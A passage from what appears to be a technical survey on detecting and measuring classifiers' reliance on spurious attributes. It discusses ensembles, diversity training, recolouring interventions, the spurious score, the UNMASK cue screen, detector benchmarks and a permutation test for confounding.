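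Sanyal and colleagues found the same reversal among more than 400 networks trained on satellite images, with region of the world as the spurious attribute and labels corrupted with a probability of 0.5. The reversal disappeared when they used clean labels, and when they stopped training early or otherwise kept the networks from memorising all the labels. Without the spurious association, accuracy in the two settings was almost unrelated, so the reversal required both the association and the memorised noise.

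Their explanation is that the relevant features cannot account for a wrong label, so a network has to use irrelevant ones to fit it. More data may not help, because it also contains more wrong labels. In a simulation with one relevant feature, 299 irrelevant ones and 20% wrong labels, larger training sets raised accuracy in the usual environment but lowered it after a shift. The simulation is close to a worst case, because they chose the direction of the shift after training, to oppose the weights the model had learned.

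## Independently trained and deliberately diverse ensembles

The ensemble game trained each member on its own environment, but most ensembles are simpler. In a deep ensemble, the members share the same network design and training data, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. ERM rewards all of them for using a spurious attribute. Averaging can reduce that reliance only if the members happen to use the attribute on different images, or to use different attributes.

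### Digits on photographic backgrounds

Hidayat's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested whether ordinary ensembles rely on a misleading background less than single networks do. It used only one artificial dataset, although each main result is an average over 20 runs.

Hidayat placed black silhouettes of MNIST digits on small photographs. Each digit had its own set of N photographs, with N between 1 and 64, so the background always identified the digit in training and the flip rate was zero at every N. A larger N only gave the network more backgrounds to memorise. In the main test, Hidayat shuffled the sets among the digits, so a 7 might appear on a photograph that had always gone with a 3. The ensembles averaged their members' class probabilities.

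The benefit of using eight networks instead of one depended strongly on N, the number of backgrounds per digit. With four backgrounds, accuracy on the shuffled images rose only from 37.5% to 42.1%. With eight, it rose from 71.3% to 88.4%, a gain of 17.1 points (95% interval 8.4 to 26.8). Adding a second network produced most of this gain. With 32 or more backgrounds, a single network scored above 91%. On a poster about the project, Hidayat concludes that ensembles help most when the shortcut is moderately strong. The association between background and label never varied, so "strong" here means easy to memorise.

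Averaging, like majority voting, helps little when single networks are usually wrong on conflicting examples. They were usually wrong when each digit had four backgrounds, and a misleading background pushes them all toward the same wrong digit.

Hidayat also measured the background-follow rate, which is the share of predictions that match the digit whose set the background came from. With eight backgrounds per digit, it fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for an ensemble of eight. The ensemble's accuracy and follow rate add up to 104.7%, so at least 4.7% of the test images must have kept a background from their own digit's set, where a correct answer counts towards both. A random shuffle of ten sets leaves one in place on average. If a tenth of the images kept their usual backgrounds and the networks classified nearly all of those correctly, then on the remaining, conflicting images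 the follow rate fell from about 19% to 7% and accuracy rose from about 68% to 87%. D would then have fallen from roughly 0.32 to 0.13.

Hidayat cautions that the follow rate of an averaged output cannot show whether the members rely less on the background or their mistakes cancel out. But the experiment's design partly resolves this. The members trained independently, and each single-network result comes from the first member of an ensemble of eight. The other seven should follow the background just as often on average, so the ensemble's lower follow rate must come from the averaging.

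It is still unclear how reliance varies among the members. Eight networks that each follow the background on a different fifth of the images could form an ensemble similar to one in which one or two networks always follow it. The members probably differed. When Hidayat drew random subsets of two or four networks from the eight, accuracy depended most on the choice of subset at intermediate N, where ensembles also helped most.

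The benefit also depended on the training loss. The results described so far come from networks trained with squared error. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the reported differences imply an accuracy of about 38% for one network and 37% for eight, again with eight backgrounds per digit. The largest gain with cross-entropy at any N was 5.3 percentage points.

Network size mattered too. The networks that gained most had only about 62,000 parameters. For pairs of a larger design, with 175,000 parameters each, the largest gain was 2.5 points, with an interval that included zero. With 16 backgrounds per digit, a single network about as large as such a pair was 25.4 points more accurate than the pair. Hidayat left out runs of the larger designs that failed to learn the training task, which may have biased this comparison.

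Ensembles helped in a different range when the test used new photographs. With four backgrounds per digit, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 67.6%, a much larger gain than on the shuffled backgrounds, possibly because a new photograph belongs to no digit's set. It therefore does not steer the networks toward the same wrong answer, and their mistakes can differ. Hidayat notes that the two tests are not directly comparable, because new photographs also change the kind of image the networks receive.

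### Many spurious features or one

Members can also differ in which spurious features they use. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argued in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that averaging such members weakens each feature's influence and can even correct examples that every member gets wrong.

In one example, a classifier has to tell dogs, cows and camels apart. In the training pictures, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. The test picture shows a brown dog on grass. One ensemble member uses the animal's shape and the background, and the other uses its shape and fur.

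| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Member using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Averaging two members' scores can correctly classify an image that both members get wrong, if they choose different wrong classes. This requires at least three classes. With two classes, if every member gives the wrong class a higher score, the average does too, so averaging cannot correct such an image in the two-class version of Colored MNIST.

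The theory generalizes this example. Each feature adds one point to the class it indicates. Reliable features always indicate the right class. The spurious features all have the same flip rate, but they fail independently of one another. Suppose a member uses two reliable features and three spurious ones. A wrong class can outscore the right one only if all three spurious features indicate it. If a second member uses two other reliable features and three other spurious ones, the average of the two members has four reliable features and six spurious ones. A wrong class then outscores the right one only if at least five of the six spurious features indicate it, which is much less likely. Ties add some errors in both cases. In a simulation with three classes and a flip rate of 0.6, accuracy was 86.6% for each member and 97.4% for their average.

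The gain shrinks if the members share features. When the two members in the simulation shared one reliable and one spurious feature, the average was 94.0% accurate. If they use exactly the same features, the formula gives no gain.

Lin and colleagues tested this with two ten-class datasets made from MNIST. In one, each digit has 32 coloured patches, and each patch indicates the label on its own. In the other, all 32 of a digit's patches have the same colour, so there is only one spurious feature. In both training sets, the colours match the label perfectly. The table gives test accuracy at three flip rates, which Lin and colleagues state as probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 that a patch takes a random colour. The random colour is sometimes the usual one.

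| Flip rate | 32 separate colours, 1 network | 32 separate colours, 16 networks | One shared colour, 1 network | One shared colour, 16 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 71.66% | 86.76% | 37.40% | 37.35% |
| 0.72 | 49.33% | 64.85% | 27.90% | 27.82% |
| 0.81 | 26.74% | 34.47% | 19.32% | 19.24% |

A rule that used only the shared colour would be right on 37%, 28% and 19% of the images. The networks trained with one shared colour are almost exactly as accurate, so they probably follow colour on nearly every image. An average of sixteen such networks does the same.

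The gains with separate colours are large, but they do not show that the ensembles ignore colour. Even at a flip rate of 0.72, each patch has the right colour for the label 28% of the time and any particular wrong colour 8% of the time. A rule that ignored the digit and took a majority vote over the colours of all 32 patches would be right about 90% of the time. The whole improvement of the ensemble of sixteen could therefore come from using the colours of more patches.

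Lin and colleagues argue that using many spurious features can work better than trying to remove them, and their results support this if the features fail independently. But a tester may want a model that ignores colour, and accuracy in these test environments would not show whether it does.

They also measured how much each network used the patches by blacking out one patch at a time and recording how much the prediction changed. Each network responded to only some of the patches, and the average of two networks responded to more of them. They published this result as a picture without numbers, so it does not show how much smaller averaging made each patch's effect.

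Evidence from natural photographs is less direct. Lin and colleagues studied WiSE-FT, an existing method that averages the weights of two networks instead of their outputs. The networks were CLIP, a pre-trained image model, and a copy of CLIP trained further on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On five altered versions of ImageNet, the averaged network had a mean accuracy of 63.0%, compared with 58.1% and 53.8% for the two individual networks. It correctly classified a substantial number of images that both of them got wrong, even after an adjustment for chance. The spurious features in these photographs are unknown, so the explanation that the two networks used different ones rests mainly on heat maps of the image regions that affected their predictions.

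According to the theory, a feature that both members use has twice the influence of an unshared one when the ensemble averages outputs, and four times the influence when it averages weights. The extra influence helps if the shared features are reliable, but if both members use a spurious attribute, averaging weights could make the ensemble depend on it more heavily.

A member with unusually large scores can also dominate the average. The copy of CLIP with further training was overconfident. On one altered dataset, it gave its chosen class an average probability of more than 70%, but its accuracy was 37%. Lin and colleagues retrained the copy with methods that limit confidence, and the averaged network's mean accuracy rose from 63.0% to 64.9%. These methods also improved the copy itself, but scaling down the original copy's weights improved the averaged network nearly as much. This suggests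 that the imbalance in confidence was the main problem.

### Training members to disagree

If members with different random starting weights all use the same attribute, the training objective can push them to differ. In *Mitigating Biases with Diverse Ensembles and Diffusion Models*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of 100 networks on data in which several cues predicted the label equally well. The cues were colour, orientation, scale and shape in a dataset of simple drawn objects, and age, ethnicity and gender in a dataset of face photographs.

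Without training that encouraged disagreement, all 100 networks relied mainly on colour for the objects and on ethnicity for the faces. The other cues were just as predictive but presumably harder to learn. Lin and colleagues' patches were much alike, which may be why different networks relied on different ones. Random starts may therefore lead networks to use different features when the features are similar, but not when one is much easier to learn than the rest.

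To make members disagree, the data must include images on which the cues conflict. Collecting such images is expensive, so Scimeca and colleagues generated them:

1. They trained a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures, on the same correlated images. They stopped this training early, because a fully trained generator mostly reproduced the combinations it had seen.
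2. They generated about 100,000 images. Some showed new combinations, such as female children or squares in a colour that had only gone with another shape.
3. They trained the 100 networks to classify the original images correctly while giving different predictions on the generated ones.

The generated images need no labels. On the original images, every cue leads to the same answer, so a network can meet the first requirement using any one of them. On the new combinations, a network that uses colour disagrees with one that uses shape, so the second requirement encourages the networks to use different cues.

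Scimeca and colleagues tested each member on a separate test set for each cue, in which the label depends only on that cue. They took the member's preferred cue to be the one on which it was most accurate. The table gives the share of members that no longer preferred the dominant cue. The ranges cover five ways of rewarding disagreement.

| Dataset and dominant cue | No push | Generated images | Real images with new combinations |
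|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, colour | 0% | 4–11% | 1–16% |
| Faces, ethnicity | 0% | 2–23% | 6–38% |

The paper's text gives 14% as the highest value for real images of objects, but the fractions it tabulates imply 16%.

In the most diverse ensemble trained on generated faces, 77 of the 100 networks still preferred ethnicity, the dominant cue. Scimeca and colleagues' conclusion that training for diversity is enough to remove dependence on the dominant cue therefore holds for only a minority of the members. They do not report which cue the averaged prediction follows. If the members' scores have similar spreads, the majority would probably decide most predictions, and the ensemble would still follow the dominant cue.

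A member's preferred cue is also a poor measure of how strongly the member uses it. A member counts as preferring shape if it is slightly more accurate on the shape test than on the others, even if it does poorly on all of them. Some members probably did do poorly on every test. In the two object ensembles where 11% of members turned away from colour, the members' average accuracy on ordinary held-out images was 78% and 79%, with a standard deviation of 20 points among members, compared with an average of 100% without the push.

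A diverse ensemble may therefore be more useful as a set of candidates than as an average. Scimeca and colleagues note that earlier work selected suitable members after training. Accuracy on the original data is not enough to identify which member to keep, so this selection requires a way to recognize the right cue, such as a few labelled examples in which the cues conflict.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

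If spurious attributes make members disagree, a tester might detect reliance without any labels. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) reports strong disagreement in ensembles of three small networks trained with a colour shortcut. The networks sorted digits into three groups, 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. A given share of the training images had their group's colour, and the rest had no colour. A second version used a single coloured pixel instead.

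Their measure of disagreement is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' own predictions. If each of the three members gives a different group a probability of 1, the measure has its maximum value of 1. If each member gives all three groups a probability of one third, the averaged prediction is the same, but the measure is zero because the members' predictions are identical.

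Wimmer and colleagues tested the ensembles on colourless images of the digit 0, which belongs to none of the groups. When every training image was coloured, the members were almost fully confident and disagreed with one another on nearly all of these images. An ensemble trained without a shortcut showed varying degrees of confidence and disagreement. The next table gives accuracy on images of digits 1 to 9 without the cue, averaged over three training runs. Guessing would score 33%.

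| Share of training images with the cue | Colour shortcut | One-pixel shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 97% |
| 50% | 95% | 87% |
| 95% | 67% | 67% |
| 100% | 41% | 68% |

These are the shares of training images that contained a colour cue. They are not flip rates, because the cue matched the label whenever it appeared. At 50%, half of the images had no colour, so the networks also had to learn the digits' shapes. At 100%, they didn't need shape and learned little about it.

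When the spurious attribute was colour, strong disagreement among the members coincided with low accuracy. When it was a single pixel and every training image contained it, the members disagreed early in training but agreed more in later epochs, even though final accuracy was still only 68% (standard error 11 points). A tester who looked only at disagreement late in training could have missed much of the problem.

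The test images also lacked the cue. A network that has learned only colour has little basis for a prediction when colour is absent, so different networks can make different predictions. A misleading colour, however, leads them all to the same wrong answer. The networks that Lin and colleagues trained with one shared colour must have agreed on most conflicting images, since nearly all their predictions seem to have followed colour. Wimmer and colleagues themselves warn that members can share a shortcut without any conflict between them.

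An earlier study, *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (Şimşek, Hall and Sagun, 2022), found the same kind of agreement on natural images. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun trained ensembles on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ranked test images by the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction, itself averaged over the course of training. The networks confidently agreed that some planes above the sea were ships and that some dogs with pointed ears were cats. A sea background occurs mainly with one other class, so it pushes every network towards the same mistake. The networks tended to disagree on images with white backgrounds, which occur with several classes.

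Şimşek and colleagues argued that ensembles help with the second kind of background but not with the first. Consistent with this, most of the accuracy gain from averaging in one common type of network came from high-entropy images. In a simpler type, most of it came from low-entropy images, so the pattern is not general. The researchers identified the spurious features by eye, and many of the confident mistakes were on mislabeled images.

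Disagreement between members is a reason to investigate, but agreement does not show that they ignore the spurious attribute. Members also disagree when images are ambiguous. A tester could compare disagreement on images without the attribute with disagreement on images where the attribute conflicts with the label. For example, if members disagree when colour is missing but agree on the wrong answer when colour is misleading, they probably all rely on colour.

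### What the studies measured for members and ensembles

These studies measured different things, and most give only part of the information needed to compare an ensemble's reliance with that of its members.

| Study | For single members | For the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Hidayat | Accuracy and follow rate, for the first member only | Accuracy and follow rate |
| Lin and colleagues | Accuracy at several flip rates; response to blacked-out patches | The same two measures |
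| Scimeca and colleagues | Preferred cue | Diversity of predictions, but no preferred cue |
| Wimmer and colleagues | No separate results | Accuracy without the cue; disagreement |
| Şimşek and colleagues | Average accuracy | Accuracy gain from averaging; entropy |

Only Lin and colleagues applied a direct measure of reliance to both the ensemble and each of its members, but they did not report the values. The Delft follow rates are reported as numbers, but not for all eight members, so it is unclear whether one or two networks always follow the background even when the ensemble's rate is low. Filling this gap would be easy because Hidayat published the code, and training all 3,710 networks in the project took about 17 hours on a laptop's graphics card.

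## Changing the attribute and watching the output

Correlations and accuracy gaps compare different images, which may differ in more than colour. An intervention avoids this problem. The tester changes only the colour of an image and runs the model on both versions, so any difference in output is due to colour.

### Measuring the effect of recolouring

If f(x, red) and f(x, green) are a model's scores for the two versions of image x, the recolouring effect on that image is

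e(x) = f(x, red) − f(x, green).

For hard predictions, a tester can report the switch rate, which is the share of images whose predicted class changes with the colour. This differs from the flip rate p, which describes a dataset. The switch rate and the recolouring effect can disagree. In the setting where Kamath and colleagues found that the simplified invariance method fails, the method has a recolouring effect of 0.67 on every image but a switch rate of zero.

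An attribute can be highly correlated with a model's output even when changing the attribute has no effect on that output. Suppose someone uses a red pen and a green pen to write ten digits with label 1 and ten with label 0. Nine of the digits with label 1 are red, and nine of those with label 0 are green. The red pen is broader, so every red digit has thick strokes and every green one has thin strokes.

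| What the model uses | Raw correlation with colour | D | Predictions that change on recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, without errors | 0.8 | 0 | 0 of 20 |
| Stroke thickness | 1 | 1 | 0 of 20 |
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 20 of 20 |

Comparing predictions within each label, which gives D, is enough to show that the model that uses shape does not rely on a spurious attribute. D cannot distinguish the other two models, because thickness and colour always go together in these data. Recolouring can distinguish them, because it changes the output only of the model that uses colour. The model that uses thickness shows no effect but still relies on a spurious attribute, since thickness is also spurious here. A zero effect therefore shows only that a model does not rely on the attribute that the tester changed.

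Effects on different images can also cancel. The model described earlier uses colour one way on thick digits and the opposite way on thin ones, so its effects of +2 and −2 average to zero. A report should therefore give the average absolute effect as well as the signed average.

The effect of changing colour on an averaged ensemble's output is the mean of the effects on its members' outputs, so it can be zero because the members ignore colour or because their effects cancel out. Running both versions of each image through every member shows which is the case.

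### The spurious score

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used an intervention to establish which of their models relied on a planted signal. They added the signal to the training images of one class, j. The spurious score then uses images without the signal that the model does not assign to class j:

spurious score = P(model predicts j after the signal is added | model does not predict j before).

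Suppose a model assigns 320 untagged images to classes other than j. If adding a tag moves 24 of them to class j, the score is 0.075. If it moves 280, the score is 0.875. Adebayo and colleagues called a model normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and signal, and spurious if its score was above 0.85 for at least one signal.

The score measures only how often predictions switch to class j. It doesn't capture changes in confidence that leave the predicted class the same, or signals that move predictions away from class j. With a threshold of 0.1, a model can change its prediction on nearly one image in ten and still count as normal.

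Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanation methods detect reliance on a spurious attribute, using models whose reliance was known. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. One kind of method draws a heat map of the pixels that matter to a prediction. On dog photographs with a tag, they scored how closely each map matched an ideal one that highlights only the tag. Four such methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on models that relied on the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 on models that did not. Because these ranges overlap, a user who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the model relied on it.

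A concept-based method, which measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept the tester names, gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the tester named them, but was less reliable at detecting the blur. Ranking training images by their influence on a prediction helped only if the tester already knew which image to examine.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who had not been warned about spurious signals gave the spurious model a median of 3 whichever explanation they saw, and 4 if they saw none. Of those who had been warned, only users of the concept-based method clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2. In that study, explanations at best helped people confirm a suspicion. The spurious score has the same limit, because a tester has to choose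 which signal to add.

### Screening cues and then removing them

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the choice of what to test in text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface cues, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. On MNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, this produced 625 candidates. They reduced these to ten by removing duplicates and faulty programs, then testing each cue's association with the labels. One of the ten was the presence of a negation word in the second sentence, which is associated with the contradiction label.

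Each of these cues then goes through a screen for signs that the model uses it. The screen takes conflicting examples, which contain the cue but do not have its usual label, and finds how often the model wrongly predicts that label. It compares this rate, r₁, with the rate r₀ among examples without the cue, using a one-sided test of two proportions:

z = (r₁ − r₀) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)],

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of examples and r is the rate in both groups together. Suppose the model predicts contradiction for 60 of 400 conflicting examples (15%) and for 320 of 4,000 examples without the cue (8%). Then z is 4.8, well above the 2.33 needed at the 1% level that Ravuru and Srivastava used. The test is one-sided because only a higher rate would suggest reliance in the usual direction.

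A cue can pass this screen without affecting the model. For instance, non-contradictions include both entailed and neutral pairs. If negation is more common in neutral pairs, and the model mistakes neutral pairs for contradictions more often than entailed pairs, r₁ will exceed r₀ even if the model ignores negation.

The counterfactual check tests this by changing the text:

1. A language model rewrites an example so that the cue disappears but the correct label stays the same.
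2. The cue's program confirms that the cue is gone, and a different language model confirms that the label still holds. If either check fails, the rewriting model tries again with feedback.
3. The classifier scores both versions. The effect is its probability for the cue's usual label after the edit, minus the probability before it.

A cue passes if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is significant at the 1% level in a paired t-test. The table gives results for two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. CivilComments contains online comments labelled for toxicity, and IMDB contains film reviews.

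| Dataset and classifier | Cues entering the screen | Passed the screen | Passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| CivilComments, BERT | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| CivilComments, RoBERTa | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| IMDB, BERT | 10 | 8 | 0 |

The check rejected 13 of the 48 results that had passed the screen. No cue could fail the screen and then pass the check, because the check was run only on cues that had passed the screen. On MNLI and CivilComments the screen rejected nothing, so only the check removed any results.

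Some of these rejections are better supported than others. The cue with the strongest association in the MNLI data, a word such as "always" in the first sentence with one such as "never" in the second, failed the check for both classifiers. But removing it lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as the 7.9 points for negation words. It failed because only 27 pairs were usable, compared with 421 for negation. Ravuru and Srivastava read the result as a real absence of reliance, although they calculate that their test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. There is stronger evidence that RoBERTa does not rely on a cue that combines a word such as "is" in the first sentence with "no" or "none" in the second. Its output barely changed across 78 pairs (p = 0.91), while BERT clearly responded to the same edits.

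The film reviews show why it matters what replaces the cue. The cues were words such as "terrible" and "excellent", and removing them changed the probability by only 0.67 points on average. But each edit had to preserve the review's verdict, so the rewritten review expressed the same opinion in other words. This suggests that BERT doesn't need those particular words, though it may still rely on others like them.

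The table can also overstate the effect of a single cue, because when a text contains several cues, the edit removes them together. On CivilComments, BERT's predicted probability of toxicity fell by 24 points after edits that removed interjections along with other cues, but the fall was not significant when the edits removed only interjections (p = 0.068).

### Removing a cue inside the network

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report that image classifiers keep using visual cues after those cues are removed inside the network. Because the removal was internal, their result is not a serious objection to tests that remove an attribute from the input.

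They ran a classifier on an original image and on a matched image without the cue, such as a bird with its usual background taken away. They then ran the original again, but at one layer replaced the network's internal values at the cue's location with those from the matched image. Their measure is the share of the full effect that this partial removal reproduces:

W = (z − z_layer) / (z − z_removed),

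where z is the original score for the predicted class, z_layer is the score after the replacement, and z_removed is the score for the image without the cue. If the original score is 5 and removing the cue from the image lowers it to 3, a replacement that lowers it to 3.2 has a W of 0.9, and one that lowers it to 4.8 has a W of 0.1.

Replacing values in early layers reproduced most of the effect, but replacing them in late layers reproduced little. In 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the dataset and network, W dropped below a threshold and stayed there for several layers. The median position of this drop was 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, information from the cue has probably spread to other locations, so replacing the values at the original location no longer removes it.

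The denominator of W is the effect of removing the cue from the input, so Wang and Lu take that effect as given. Their study does not show a classifier using a cue that was never in its input. They also kept only cases in which removing the cue lowered the score by a set amount, so the percentages describe cues already known to matter. Testers should therefore remove the cue from the input or early in the network. If a late, local replacement changes nothing, the model may still rely on the cue.

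Their baseline result gives less reason to trust edits to the input. They removed the cue from the input, measured the distance between the resulting prediction and the one for the matched image, and divided it by the same distance for the unedited image. The ratio was 0.36 on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and 0.41 on UrbanCars, a similar dataset of cars. The matched images would score zero, so the baseline presumably used different edits. If so, two ways of removing the same cue can give noticeably different answers, and a tester should try more than one.

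### Why the sign matters

Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, describe an intervention on a network's features, the numbers that its final classifier receives. From each image's features, they remove the component along the direction from one attribute group's average features to the other's. They then calculate how much accuracy drops in each group and use the absolute difference between the two drops as their summary measure.

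Taking the absolute value hides whether the attribute helps the model classify a group correctly (exploitation) or causes mistakes (interference).

| | Red images, before → after | Green images, before → after | Drop for red | Unsigned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 95% → 75% | 80% → 80% | +20 points | 20 points |
| Interference | 75% → 95% | 80% → 80% | −20 points | 20 points |

Deng and colleagues say that the unsigned values they plot do not establish exploitation or interference. They add that the signed drops would not identify the cause either, because the removed direction may contain information about the class.

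Colored MNIST gives an extreme case. Suppose a model's only feature is the digit's shape. At p = 0.1, most red digits are from 5 to 9, so the feature's average differs between red and green images, and removing that difference removes shape. The model then gives every image the same class. If that class is 1, accuracy rises from 75% to 90% on red images and falls from 75% to 10% on green ones. The unsigned gap is 80 points even though the model ignores colour, whereas recolouring the images would correctly show no effect. If the class is 0, the two groups change places and the gap is the same.

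Being able to predict an attribute from a model's features is also weak evidence that the model uses it. Deng and colleagues studied a network that recognized blond hair in celebrity photographs. It was at least 86.3% accurate in every group defined by hair colour and sex, yet they could predict a person's sex from its features with 92.5% accuracy. When they trained a new final classifier on the same features with the original biased data, accuracy in the worst group fell to 40.7%. The features allowed a model to rely on sex, but whether it did depended on the final classifier.

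A signed measure can cause a different mistake if the tester considers only one sign. UNMASK excludes any cue whose removal raises the probability of the label the cue usually accompanies, so it would fail to flag a model that uses a cue in reverse, as some models trained for invariance do with colour.

### Testing the detectors

Testers rarely know which attributes a trained network relies on, so it is hard to judge whether a detection method is right. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 models whose reliance is known. Each model joins two existing networks. One scores how clearly an image contains an object, such as a bird, and the other checks for an attribute, such as a beach. If the object is present but the attribute is not, the model lowers its score. A setting between 0 and 1 controls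 how much, and higher values mean stronger reliance.

The attributes fall into 18 types, including colour, material, background, and the age or sex of a person in the picture. Some of the models rely on unusual combinations, such as ties worn by women, so a method cannot succeed just by guessing common biases.

Li and colleagues used the benchmark to test an AI agent that looks for attributes a model relies on without being told which ones to consider. The agent proposes an attribute, generates or edits images to test it, and then checks whether its conclusion predicts the model's scores on new images. If not, it starts again. Its descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better after several rounds and when the built-in reliance was stronger. This partly addresses the problem that Adebayo and colleagues identified, of finding a signal that nobody suspects.

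The agent did worse when it had to find more than one attribute. In ten additional models, it found both attributes in four of the five that required both, but in only one of the five that responded to either. If a model responds to either attribute, changing one while the other is present has no effect, so a tester who changes attributes one at a time can miss both.

Researchers could use the same models to test a correlation check or a recolouring test, although Li and colleagues did not do this. Varying the strength of the reliance would show how small an effect a method can detect, and turning the reliance off would show how often the method gives a false alarm. But success on these models might not carry over to ordinary networks. The attribute acts through a separate part of each model and always raises the score, whereas a trained network can mix it with other features or use it to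 lower the score. Models trained on planted signals, like those of Adebayo and colleagues, are closer to the real case, but researchers have to measure how much these models rely on the signal because they can't set it directly.

### The objection that edited inputs are unnatural

An edit may change more than the attribute. Painting over a background can leave blurred edges or an odd patch, and the model may respond to those. The model may also behave erratically because it never saw such an image in training. In either case, the measured effect would be a poor guide to how the model treats ordinary images.

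The objection is weak for Colored MNIST, where every digit occurs in both colours and a recoloured image looks like an original. The same is largely true of Waterbirds and UrbanCars, whose creators made the original images by pasting objects onto backgrounds. Wang and Lu used the same process to make the versions without the cue. They also excluded edits with obvious faults, but this does not remove faults that only a network can detect.

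With text, the greater danger is that the edit changes the correct answer. A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits that UNMASK had accepted and judged that 94 had kept the label. On MNLI, 45 of 50 had kept it, and the five failures were borderline, such as "never" becoming "rarely". That 10% error rate could still matter. If a tenth of the edits turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the probability of contradiction rightly fell by 80 percentage points on each, the average would fall by 8 points, about the size of the effect for negation words, even if the model didn't rely on the cue.

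Comparing the classifiers partly answers whether faulty edits caused the changes in output. BERT and RoBERTa received identical edits, and for three cues BERT's probability of contradiction fell by 7 to 10 points while RoBERTa's changed by less than 3. Faulty edits should have affected both, so they probably do not explain BERT's response to those cues. The comparison cannot answer the question for the six cues that affected both classifiers.

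A tester can also make a control edit, which changes the input in the same way but keeps the attribute, for example by replacing one grassy background with another. Subtracting the control's effect removes much of the effect of the editing itself. The direction of the change also helps distinguish reliance on the attribute from a reaction to the editing. With five classes, there is no obvious reason why a clumsy edit would move 85% of images to the one class associated with the attribute in training. This evidence is weaker with two classes, because any changed prediction must move to the only other class.

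Li and colleagues checked some of their agent's findings on unedited photographs. The agent had concluded that YOLOv8, a network that detects objects in street scenes, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. On generated images, the average score for pedestrians was 0.54 with a crosswalk and 0.33 without one. On real photographs, the scores were 0.49 and 0.07. All five findings they checked went in the same direction on generated and real images, but the sizes of the effects differed. For wine glasses, which the agent had tested with another network, the difference was 0.06 on generated images and 0.01 on real ones.

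Real photographs with and without crosswalks also differ in other ways, such as how far away the pedestrians are, so this check brings back the problem that editing was meant to solve. However, it avoids errors introduced by editing, while a well-controlled edit can keep the pedestrians' distance the same. Agreement between the two methods is therefore better evidence than either result alone.

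## Data in which the attribute cannot be changed

A tester can record a patient's age or the hospital that took a scan, but cannot change either one while keeping the rest of the image the same. The attribute may also be relevant to the label. Many diseases become more common with age, so a model is not always wrong to use it. Instead of editing the image, a tester can compare predictions among patients with the same outcome, or retrain the model so that it represents the attribute more or less strongly.

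### A permutation test that holds the outcome fixed

*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) proposed the partial confounder test, where "confounder" means the recorded attribute. Its null hypothesis is equalized odds, meaning that predictions are independent of the attribute given the true outcome. The test also handles continuous outcomes and attributes. It requires only each person's outcome, attribute and prediction, so it can be run without retraining the model.

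1. Fit a statistical model of the attribute given the outcome. For a numerical attribute this is a smooth curve with normally distributed errors, and for a categorical one it is a multinomial logistic regression.
2. Produce many shuffled copies of the attribute. The algorithm repeatedly pairs people up and decides at random whether to swap their values.
3. Calculate R² between the predictions and the real attribute, and between the predictions and each shuffled copy.
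4. The p-value is the share of shuffled copies with an R² at least as large as the real one.

The odds of a swap between persons i and j are

q(cⱼ | yᵢ) q(cᵢ | yⱼ) / [q(cᵢ | yᵢ) q(cⱼ | yⱼ)],

where c is the attribute, y is the outcome and q is the model from step 1. In Colored MNIST with a flip rate of 0.1, two images with the same label swap colours at even odds. A red image with label 1 and a green one with label 0 swap at odds of (0.1 × 0.1)/(0.9 × 0.9), or 1 to 81, because the swap would turn two aligned images into conflicting ones. The shuffled colours therefore keep their association with the label but lose any further link to the predictions. An ordinary shuffle would destroy both, and the test would then reject a colour-blind model.

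Spisak cites a theorem by Shah and Peters that no test of conditional independence can both control false alarms and have useful power for every possible distribution, so any such test needs some assumption. His test makes assumptions about how the attribute depends on the outcome, which a tester can inspect, but none about the predictions. In his simulations, a partial correlation based on ranks gave too many false alarms when the relationships were slightly curved or non-normal, while his test failed only when the data were extremely skewed. With 1,000 people, its power to detect an attribute that contributed about 4% of the variance in predictions was at least 94%. With 100 people, the attribute had to contribute about 12% for the power to reach 75%.

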